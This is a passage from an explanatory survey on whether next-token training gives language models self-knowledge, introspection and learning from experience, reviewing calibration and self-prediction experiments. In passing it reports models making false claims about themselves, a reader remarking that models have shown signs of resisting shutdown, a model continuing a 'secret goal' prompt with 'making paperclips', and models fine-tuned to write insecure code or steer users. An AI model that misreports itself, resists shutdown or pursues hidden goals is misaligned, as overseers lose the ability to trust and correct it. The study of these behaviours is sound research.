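# Can Next-Token Prediction Give Language Models Self-Reference and Learning from Experience?

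## What next-token training does, and what the two abilities are

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for each piece of text, or token, that could come next. Developers first train it by next-token prediction, which means adjusting it on a very large body of writing, mostly by people, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Some researchers argue that this training cannot give a model an accurate picture of itself or the ability to learn from what happens to it, because the model only learns to match text that others wrote. Others argue that both abilities arise as by-products, because predicting some kinds of text well may require them. The two sides often mean quite different things by "self" and "learning", so much of the dispute is about definitions.

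### Tokens and the loss

A token is the unit of text a model processes, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, explains next-token training with a chunk of five tokens. Shifting the chunk by one place gives four prediction problems, in which the model predicts the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. The text provides both the inputs and the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. A mask inside the network prevents each position from using the tokens after it.

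The context window is the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* puts the limit for its flagship models at a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Anthropic also warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

The loss is the number that training pushes down. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a model with weights $\theta$ it is

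$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

usually averaged over the number of tokens. Suppose the recorded text runs "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and after the first five words the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.6 (treating each city as one token). That position costs $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ nats, a nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. The training program then works out how each weight contributed to the cost and nudges all of them to reduce it. At the network's output the nudge has a simple form: the score for the recorded token goes up in proportion to one minus its probability, here 0.8, and every other token's score goes down in proportion to its own probability, so "Sydney" takes most of the loss. Once training has raised "Canberra" to 0.5, the same position costs 0.69. A probability of 0.01 would have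 cost 4.61.

If the training text had contained "Sydney" instead, the same calculation would have raised the probability of "Sydney". The loss measures how well predictions match the text, regardless of whether the text is true. When the same context has different continuations in the text, the model minimizes its average loss by matching their proportions. If a context continues one way seven times in ten and another way three times, assigning probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.61, while assigning 0.99 to the more common continuation gives 1.39.

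A model that predicts one token at a time can, in principle, represent any distribution over texts if its predictions are good enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain why in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities. This does not guarantee that training will find such a model.

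### Teacher forcing

During training, the model always predicts from the recorded text. If it favours "Sydney" where the text has "Canberra", it still predicts the next word from the text up to and including "Canberra", and never has to continue from "Sydney". Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training fast because the whole text is known in advance, so the network can score every position in one pass.

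In use, the model picks each token itself, appends it to the context and predicts again from the result, so its own choices become its input. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing training from use because critics of next-token prediction often attribute the faults of one to the other. The best-known criticism concerns use. If each token has a one per cent chance of error, a 200-token answer contains at least one error about 87 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that training produced an accurate predictor. The argument that a model has no reason to model itself is instead based on the training phase, where the model's own output never appears.

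### Which training stages count as next-token prediction

The models that people talk to have gone through several kinds of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes that family a convenient example.

Pretraining came first, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and one to lengthen the context window. All three stages used the next-token loss, and the result is a base model. The team deliberately included instruction examples and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning of the kind models produce before an answer), so even the base model's training data were not simply human writing.

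Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Supervised fine-tuning, one form of it, is still next-token prediction. It applies the same loss to a smaller, chosen set of examples, often counting only the tokens of the assistant's reply. The larger reasoning model in the Olmo family was fine-tuned on about 2.25 million examples, many with answers generated by other models.

Preference training differs from next-token prediction in that it uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The model still reads both answers under teacher forcing, but the training signal comes from the contrast between them. To train Olmo, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Further fine-tuning on the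 larger model's reasoning made Olmo worse, while preference training that paired such reasoning with worse answers made it better.

Reinforcement learning departs further from next-token prediction, because there is no recorded next token to match. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a checker scores each one, and training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so a right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. In the Olmo reasoning models, this was also the only stage to use on-policy data, meaning sequences produced by the model being trained.

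Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, think the field should be organised by this last distinction, whose outputs the model learns from, ahead of the form of the loss. A borderline case shows why both the source of the outputs and the form of the loss matter. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which the model repeatedly answers questions, a filter keeps the correct and reasonably short answers, and the model is trained on those answers with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The loss is still next-token prediction, but the model is learning from its own output, and the filter serves as a reward.

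### Self-reference

In its weakest form, self-reference is only talk about oneself. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Human writers say such things about their drafts, and the training text is full of their writing. Nobody disputes that prediction produces such talk.

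Describing oneself accurately requires more, but sometimes only a memorised fact. "I am GPT-4o" is true when GPT-4o writes it, but *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) notes that the fact is probably in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. The Olmo team, for example, included 290 prompts about the model's identity in its fine-tuning set and filtered out answers that gave another name. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls such a statement accurate but ungrounded. A grounded description depends causally on the thing described, so it would change if the thing changed. A model has a self-model if it has information about its own behaviour, knowledge or internal states and can use it. Accurate statements are evidence of a self-model, but a memorised name is a very limited self-model.

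The most demanding grade is privileged access: the model has knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. The idea comes from philosophy of mind. A person can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by the signs. Turning this into a test for a model means deciding what the observer gets to see, and here the definitions part ways:

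- Binder and colleagues give the observer the most. A model has introspective access to a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.
- Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the observer only the model's input and output texts. The fact must be unrecoverable from those, yet present in the model's internal states.
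- Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a budget. The model's route to the fact must be more reliable than any route open to a third party at equal or lower computational cost.

These can give different results for the same case. An observer who reads only the conversation may miss a quirk that a developer wrote into the fine-tuning data, but one who has the training data would not.

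Comșa and Shanahan propose a lower bar, counting a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and an internal state or mechanism caused it. Their example is sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among probable tokens. A model can write a sentence, judge how wild it is and infer the setting. Song and colleagues object that a report can meet this standard without introspection. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes, he can correctly report that he has a fever without having introspected. When they repeated the temperature task on four models, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The stricter notion is more useful for asking what prediction can produce, because a model that merely reads its own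 output well is using the same ability it uses to read other people's text.

### Learning from experience

Developers normally freeze a model's weights once training ends, so using the model doesn't change them. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that store their own skills, concludes that any adaptation must then come through the input.

Improvement within one context is in-context learning. In one task from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an agent answers 40 questions about a database with a deliberately obscured layout. For example, a column called "vrf" holds verified status, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. An agent that works out the conventions early needs fewer queries later, with no change to its weights.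 To separate this learning from the ability the agent already had, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its history and once starting fresh on every question, and subtract the second score from the first. A strong model that scores equally well in both runs therefore has a gain of zero.

Stored text lets the improvement outlast the context. The agent writes notes to a file, and the surrounding software loads them into the context window in a later session. The weights stay frozen here too, so without the notes the model loses the improvement.

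The remaining way is to change the weights. *Cortex* (2026) defines the aim as taking a model and a context that improves its performance, then producing an updated model that does as well without the context and loses nothing else. The update can itself use the next-token loss, applied to a record of the experience. The loss therefore doesn't require the weights to stay frozen. Freezing them is a deployment decision, which *Memento-Skills* attributes to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Lasting improvement during use, whether through notes or weights, is usually called continual learning.

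Another test, which applies to all of these, is whether the learner can surpass everything it was shown. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess transcripts and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that sampling at low temperature, which favours the most probable moves, can produce this. For example, suppose three players each blunder in a different third of positions and otherwise find the best move. In every position, two of the three play the best move, so a model that always picks the most common move never blunders. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill denoising, and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalization. Every good move in this example was already in the data. Finding a good move that no player had made, and that nothing in the games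 implied, would be a harder test, and it matters most to people who think learning needs contact with the world.

### Three questions that run together

Asking whether next-token prediction can produce this ability may mean asking what the loss rewards. The loss rewards whatever raises the probability of the recorded token, so it rewards self-models and learning procedures only where they raise that probability.

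The answer may also depend on the training data. With the same loss, a model learns different things from a novel, a conversation in which an assistant correctly describes its limits, and an agent trajectory, which records an agent's actions and the observations that followed them. Training a model to reproduce the recorded actions is imitation learning, and what the model can learn depends on whose actions they were and whether the actions improve over the course of the record.

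Or the question may be about what a trained network with frozen weights can do. This does not simply follow from the other two. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must list the steps of the path that ends at a given goal. The loss rewards the right answer and the data contain it. But teacher forcing always supplies the previous step, which makes the next one a trivial lookup, so the networks learned the lookup and failed to learn which path to take. Conversely, a mechanism that formed because it helped predict other people's text could presumably serve some other purpose as well.

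It is a mistake to argue that models cannot know themselves because they "only predict text", since what a network learns depends on its training data as well as its loss. The opposite mistake is to credit next-token prediction with an ability found in a finished assistant, when preference training or reinforcement learning may have produced it.

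## The dispute over whether prediction can produce a self-model

The most direct argument against a self-model is that the training target doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the loss never rewards a statement about that behaviour for being true. Under teacher forcing, the target comes from recorded text, which in pretraining someone else usually wrote. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of three-digit multiplications wrong. The web pages it trains on would contain the same words if it got 5 per cent wrong, or none.

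The loss can even reward false statements. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who write online about an arithmetic exercise say "I found this hard" and 30 per cent say "I found this easy". The model minimizes its loss by matching those proportions, however good it is at arithmetic. If a model never made a mistake and therefore gave "easy" a probability of 0.99, its average loss would be 3.23 nats, compared with 0.61 for a model that matched the proportions.

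Finished assistants still make false statements of this sort. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives several examples. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the network draws on the people it learned to imitate in pretraining.

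But this argument covers only what a model states about itself, and the loss also depends on how confident the model's predictions are. Suppose the training text contains the line "347 × 28 = 9716", and treat the answer as one token. If the model's own calculation is right six times in ten, giving its result a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.99 lowers the average loss by about 1.2 nats. An internal signal of whether this particular calculation had gone well would lower the loss further. Predicting other people's text therefore does reward some information about the model's own state, which shows up in the probabilities. The loss doesn't require the model to be able to put that information into words. Researchers have tested whether models can do so anyway by asking them to rate their own answers and predict their own behaviour.

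The argument is also weak when applied to reinforcement learning, where training scores the model's own answers. But the scoring rewards correct self-description only if someone designs it to. A checker that scores only the answer to a sum, for example, does not test whether the model describes itself correctly.

### Whose "I" it is

A second argument accepts that a model may say true things in the first person but denies that those statements are about the network. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To write that, it needed some representation of what David wanted, but if David had said "I" in the story, the word would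 have referred to David.

On this account, the assistant that people talk to is another character. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the network predicts what the assistant would say, and post-training refines the character. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* applies it to a chatbot that tells a user it likes them. GPT is predicting how a particular character would answer, and would produce a threat if the character were Darth Vader, so it neither likes the user nor is lying.

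In the discussion of *the void* (2025), an essay by nostalgebraist on how developers created the assistant character, nostalgebraist objects to assistants that call themselves next-token predictors. The description is arguably inaccurate, because the network does the predicting and the character is what it predicts. And if the network's only information about the character is that the character says whatever the network predicts, the network has no basis for predicting one reply over another. In nostalgebraist's view, developers chose this self-description and could have chosen a different one.

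Some experiments support the idea that models learn about the assistant much as they learn about anyone else. In one, described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", with no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations that tracks how strongly the model is playing the assistant. Pushing the activations the opposite way seemed to make models stop identifying as AIs. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters.

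The character argument is compatible with a self-model. If a network uses information about how the assistant behaves while producing the assistant's behaviour, it has information about its own behaviour. But the argument does cast doubt on whether the model's statements about itself are grounded in self-observation. When Pangolin outputs "I answer in German" and then answers in German, the statement is true, but the statement and the behaviour both come from the same training sentences, and the model did not have to observe itself. If later training changed the behaviour in some other way, the statement could stay the same.

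The network's limits can also make a self-description wrong. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. Similarly, an assistant may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because the network can't do the task, even though the character is supposed to be competent. A self-description drawn from the character would then overstate what the network can do. Self-descriptions may also fail to match conduct. One reader of *the void* pointed out that assistants say they would not resist being shut down, while models have shown signs of resisting. The same reader set out three possibilities: a self-model and behaviour could influence each other during a conversation, they could do so only during training, or the self-model could have no effect on behaviour. In the Pangolin case, a description was enough to change what the model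 did, which counts against the third possibility.

Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They note that post-training creates some internal representations the base model lacked. The argument is strongest for base models and weakens the more post-training shapes the network.

### Hofstadter's loops and Aaronson's reply

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a more general reason for doubt in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he put self-reference at the centre of the mind. His model was a proof by the logician Kurt Gödel. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had designed the formal system of *Principia Mathematica* so that its statements could not refer to themselves. Gödel gave every formula in the system a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about formulas. He then constructed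 a statement that amounts to the claim that it has no proof in the system. Hofstadter called this kind of structure a strange loop and argued that a human "I" is one too, since a brain made only of molecules also contains, at another level, a model of itself.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has nothing like this in its design. For each token, the computation runs in one direction, from the input through a stack of layers to the output, and no component is built to represent the whole. A follower of Hofstadter might have expected such a system to have no self, and probably little intelligence.

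Hofstadter himself reacted differently. In 2023 he told Amy Jo Kim, in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*, that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network that runs in only one direction, and that this "just shows that I'm naive". He got no sense of an "I" from a pharmacy's telephone system that says "gotcha", but he said that with GPT-4 there seemed to be something more that merited the word. In his view, symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world, and the newer systems' words often did. He inferred that the systems therefore had ideas, that having ideas meant they were thinking, and that thinking meant they had some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and did not know how far along it the systems were.

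Hofstadter was less impressed by what the systems wrote about selves. When GPT-4 explained, in his voice, why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he called the text "a travesty" (The Decoder, 2023, *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"*). It is a clear case of fluent first-person writing with no access to the person it describes. In a letter to a reader, reprinted by Marcus in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter complained of dozens of emails that treat recursion as "some kind of holy grail" and are full of excited phrases supplied by language models. Although he changed his mind about what machines can do, he has kept his theory of the self. When Horgan (2025) asked him, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, whether strange loops solve the mind-body problem, he answered that his 2007 book on them explains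 quite clearly what "I" and consciousness are.

When a model generates text, each token it picks becomes part of its next input. Commenters on a transcript of the 2023 interview, posted as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, argued about whether this supplies the missing loop. Some thought it made a transformer equivalent to a network with internal loops, while others compared it to a person who writes down thoughts and rereads them. The second comparison is closer. When a transformer processes a new token, it can use what its lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but what the top layer computed gets back to the bottom only through the token that was picked. Even a much richer loop would not be enough for a self-model, since a thermostat responds to the heat it has caused without representing anything about itself.

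In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) sets this loop aside for a similar reason, calling it "just dynamical feedback". He mainly argues that nobody had to build self-reference into language models. Models discuss themselves, Gödel's theorem and the current conversation better than most people do, and in his view they learned to do this from the same pretraining that taught them to discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics. He makes an exception for the developer's instructions that tell a model its name and role. He compares language models to the electronic computer, whose designers only had to make the instruction set universal, meaning able to express any computation. A program that counts the characters in a file can then count the characters in its own source code, though nobody designed the machine for that.

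Aaronson concedes that a strange loop might emerge in a trained network, and that Hofstadter never said in his book that anyone had to engineer one. Russell and Whitehead tried to keep self-reference out of their system, but Gödel showed that it got in anyway because the system could express enough arithmetic. If the same can happen in a network, the lack of a loop in its design is very little evidence about whether training produces one.

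But the comparison with computers supports less than it may seem to. A standard result in computability theory, Kleene's recursion theorem, states that for any computable procedure $f$ that takes a program's code and an input $x$, there is a program $p$ with

$$p(x) = f(p, x).$$

The theorem guarantees that some program behaves as if it had been given its own code. It doesn't guarantee that every program does, and a payroll program typically has no information about its own code. A language model similarly doesn't receive its own weights as input. It can talk about any subject, including itself, but what it says about itself can only be as good as the information it has.

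In a comment under Aaronson's post, Alexis Hunt describes asking a model why it had used a Russian word in a conversation held in English and French. The model answered that this was probably a glitch, because multilingual models are known to slip when a word in another language is very close to the intended one. That may well be right, but anyone who had read about multilingual models would have said the same without examining this one. Hunt wonders whether people do any better when they attribute a mistake to a Freudian slip. Aaronson argues against the idea that conversational intelligence requires built-in self-reference. His argument shows that prediction produces talk about oneself, and it makes accurate general statements unsurprising. It gives no reason to expect that a model has privileged access to its own workings, which Aaronson doesn't claim.

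### Text by and about language models

The missing-reward argument depends on the assumption that the training text has nothing to do with the model. This was a fair assumption when there were few language models to write about. Now there are articles about chatbots' mistakes, papers that measure them and conversations users have posted. When the training text is a transcript from an earlier model, that model chose the target tokens. A network can then lower its loss by learning how language models behave, including what they refuse and which sums they get wrong.

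These facts concern other models, usually older ones. They become self-knowledge only if a network treats itself as one of the systems described and resembles them. The web contains many complaints that chatbots can't count the r's in "strawberry". A newer model that counts them correctly might still describe itself as bad at counting letters, because training rewarded it for predicting such complaints about similar models.

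Fiction has a similar effect. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a runaway AI in thought experiments and stories. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave the model this goal.

Training a model on a description of itself can also make the description true, as it did for Pangolin. Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, found that adding descriptions of AI behaving badly to a model's pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. A model trained this way could describe itself accurately because the same text had shaped both its behaviour and its description of that behaviour.

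Text about models can therefore produce a real self-model that is often accurate and affects behaviour. Such text alone can't produce privileged access, because anyone who reads it can learn the same facts, as the observer in Binder and colleagues' test can.

### Closing the loop between acting and perceiving

Learning from the effects of one's own actions would be a different source of self-knowledge. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) approaches it through active inference, a theory from neuroscience which holds that an animal constantly tries to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses. The animal does this both by revising its predictions and by acting on the world, so it keeps observing the results of its own actions.

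Kulveit and colleagues argue that a language model already has most of this. Training is its perception, with text in place of sense data. Its outputs are actions, since they end up on web pages, in other software and in plans that users carry out. What it mostly lacks is a way to perceive the results. When they wrote, developers trained a new generation about once a year, and little of what the previous generation had caused found its way back into training. They expected the gap to close in one of three ways, each tighter than the one before:

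- Model outputs appear on the internet, and developers leave them in the next model's training data.
- Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
- The model learns continuously, with its outputs and the users' responses as the training signal.

They predict that models will become more self-aware as the loop tightens, and illustrate this with a thought experiment. A person whose only sensory input is a stream from dozens of security cameras has to work out which figure on the screens is them. Someone could tell them their hair colour, or they could wave a hand and see which figure waves. Text about models is like the hair colour, a description that the model has to match to itself, whereas waving lets the person identify themselves without a description.

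The paper offers this as a prediction and reports no experiment, but the mechanism in the second case is easy to follow. Suppose the training data include a model's own conversations, and users often reply "that's wrong" after it multiplies large numbers. Predicting those replies requires information about when this model's answers are wrong. The next-token loss then rewards that knowledge, contrary to the missing-reward argument. Fine-tuning often leaves users' words out of the loss, which removes this reward. The next version must also be similar enough to the one in the logs, or it learns about a predecessor instead of itself. Kulveit and colleagues make that similarity a condition for closing the loop.

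A self-model learned this way would be grounded, because a model with different habits would have caused different replies. It is less clear whether it would give the model privileged access. A person who waves knows which hand they meant to move before it appears on any screen, unlike a stranger watching the same screens. But a language model's actions are tokens, so a stranger with the logs could match them to the replies and learn the same regularities. To know more about itself than the stranger does, the model would have to use information that never appears in the transcript, such as a plan it formed before it began to write. Researchers look for that kind of access by inserting a concept directly into a model's activations and asking whether the model detects it.

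## What models know about their own behaviour

Information about its own reliability helps a network predict text, and researchers look for that information by measuring calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time, and the next-token loss rewards calibration.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is one token, such as A or B, so a model with calibrated token probabilities also has calibrated answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models were often calibrated on such questions, and that larger models were better calibrated. They also gave models a harder task, predicting before they answered a question whether they would get it right. Binder and colleagues point out that calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee success at this task. They describe the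 2022 evidence that models predicted their own success better than that of other models as mixed but generally positive.

### Confidence in whole answers

Confidence is harder to measure on open-ended questions, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, among questions with 70 per cent confidence, the largest group is correct 70 per cent of the time.

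The loss isn't defined in terms of meanings, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple correction. Suppose that on questions where a model is 70 per cent confident, it is right only 60 per cent of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would cut its average loss on these questions by about 0.02 nats. To do so, the model has to multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by 0.643 and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one.

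But a language model can only make this correction one token at a time. Say that it opens its answer with "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "Sydney" with 0.1 and "It's" with 0.4, and that after "It's" the two cities are equally likely. Its total probability for Canberra is then 0.7. Write $x$ for the question, $z_i$ for the $i$-th token of the answer, and $g_i$ for the probability that the answer ends up in the largest group, given the question and the tokens up to and including $z_i$. Multiplying the group by a factor $c$ changes the next-token probabilities to

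$$p'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl(1 - g_i + c\,g_i\bigr).$$

With $c = 0.643$, "Canberra" falls to 0.43, "Sydney" rises to 0.13 and "It's" rises to 0.44. To get the last number right, the network needs the information that half of its own answers beginning with "It's" would go on to name Canberra, but it does not need information about which city is the capital.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated over meanings if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy for the network to learn. If so, a base model should be calibrated wherever it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

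Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations, using models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and four sets of questions, two in mathematics and two in general knowledge. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step first, they were poorly calibrated on mathematics. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it much less than 100% of the time, so they were underconfident. This fits the explanation, since a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it in advance. To check the explanation further, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of several base models to produce the model's answer distribution directly from the question. Where the add-on learned this easily, the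 model tended to be well calibrated.

Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version that also had preference training. We would expect this from the losses, since preference training doesn't reward a model for matching frequencies.

So next-token prediction can give a network information about what it is about to write, which is a narrow self-model. An outside observer can get the same information by sampling 50 answers and counting how often each one appears. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test whether the models could put their confidence into words.

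### Models that predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models directly about their own behaviour. In a typical question, the model is given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of what it would write next. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers check the answer by running the model on the original prompt.

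The models, from OpenAI and Meta, were already trained as assistants. At first, their predictions of their own behaviour were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on kinds of prompts not in this training.

To test whether the models were using more than the examples, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's answers 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o reached 49.4 per cent on its own answers, and Llama reached 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o's. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the advantage. More data didn't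 close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

The self-trained models also had information that the training examples left out. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, so the second letter is "a" 70 per cent of the time. The examples gave only the most likely answer, yet the models' predictions came close to the full distribution. In one task, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after self-training, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour.

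Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates itself before it produces a token, first computing what it would write and then the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. They couldn't beat the simple baseline at predicting the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Nor did they have an advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, which here means dropping an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own sycophancy with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

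The missing-reward argument doesn't apply to this training, because the correct answers depended on what the model itself would do. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on the right examples can teach an already trained assistant to report some facts about itself. Its earlier training had not been enough for it to answer these questions correctly.

### The objection from similar models

A model might predict its own behaviour better than another model can simply because the two models differ. For example, Llama's guesses about how "a language model" would continue a sentence will tend to fit Llama better than GPT-4o's guesses will. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore uses a stricter test, in which a model's reports should fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of a nearly identical model. All three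 researchers also worked on the sampling-temperature experiment.

They used 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Some were near twins, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. For pairs of sentences such as linguists use, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference in log probability,

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

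For the other measure, the researchers asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own.

The models mostly answered the grammar questions correctly, but their stated preferences hardly tracked their own probabilities. On the 294 pairs where the models differed enough to be informative, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. A model's statements matched its twin's probabilities about as well as they matched its own. In a second experiment, the models judged which of two words better continues a text, and the result was the same. Some of these texts were strings of random words, which have no right continuation that could make the models agree.

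In a similar second part of the temperature experiment, Song and colleagues found that models judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than that of other models' sentences, and no better than chance.

Models without special training did poorly in both these results and those of Binder and colleagues, but the results differ on what the training added. Binder and colleagues gave both predictors the same examples but did not control for how similar the models were, so the objection weakens their comparison between Llama and GPT-4o.

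Another of their experiments holds up better. They took a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them about the model, which changed its behaviour on other prompts too. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, even though the two versions had nearly the same training. The experiment lacked an outside model trained on the same 1,000 answers, which would have shown how much of the change an observer could have foreseen.

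The twin test can also miss real introspection. If two models behave identically and each simulates itself perfectly, each model's reports will match the other's behaviour as well as its own. The test can detect introspection only where the twins differ, and they don't differ much. But the correlations in the grammar study were so low that there was little accurate self-report to explain.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that models without any fine-tuning estimated their own behaviour better on average than other models did (p = 0.021). The four tasks included predicting a given word of their own reply and writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model had to guess a secret word. Similarity is a serious alternative explanation, since a copy that associates words in the same way will find the clues easier even if the model that wrote them used no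 knowledge of itself.

In one experiment, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. That may be self-knowledge, or asking for a prediction may just have prompted a more careful answer.

### Tendencies learned from examples

Binder and colleagues trained their models to answer questions about themselves. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky lotteries over safe ones, without training them to describe it. When asked about its predisposition, a model trained this way answered "Risk-seeking".

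Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on instruction-tuned models with between 9 and 32 billion parameters. They counted how often a model's answers about itself matched the tendency it had learned:

| Learned behaviour | Training across all layers | Minimal change to one layer |
|---|---|---|
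| Choosing risky lotteries | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 |

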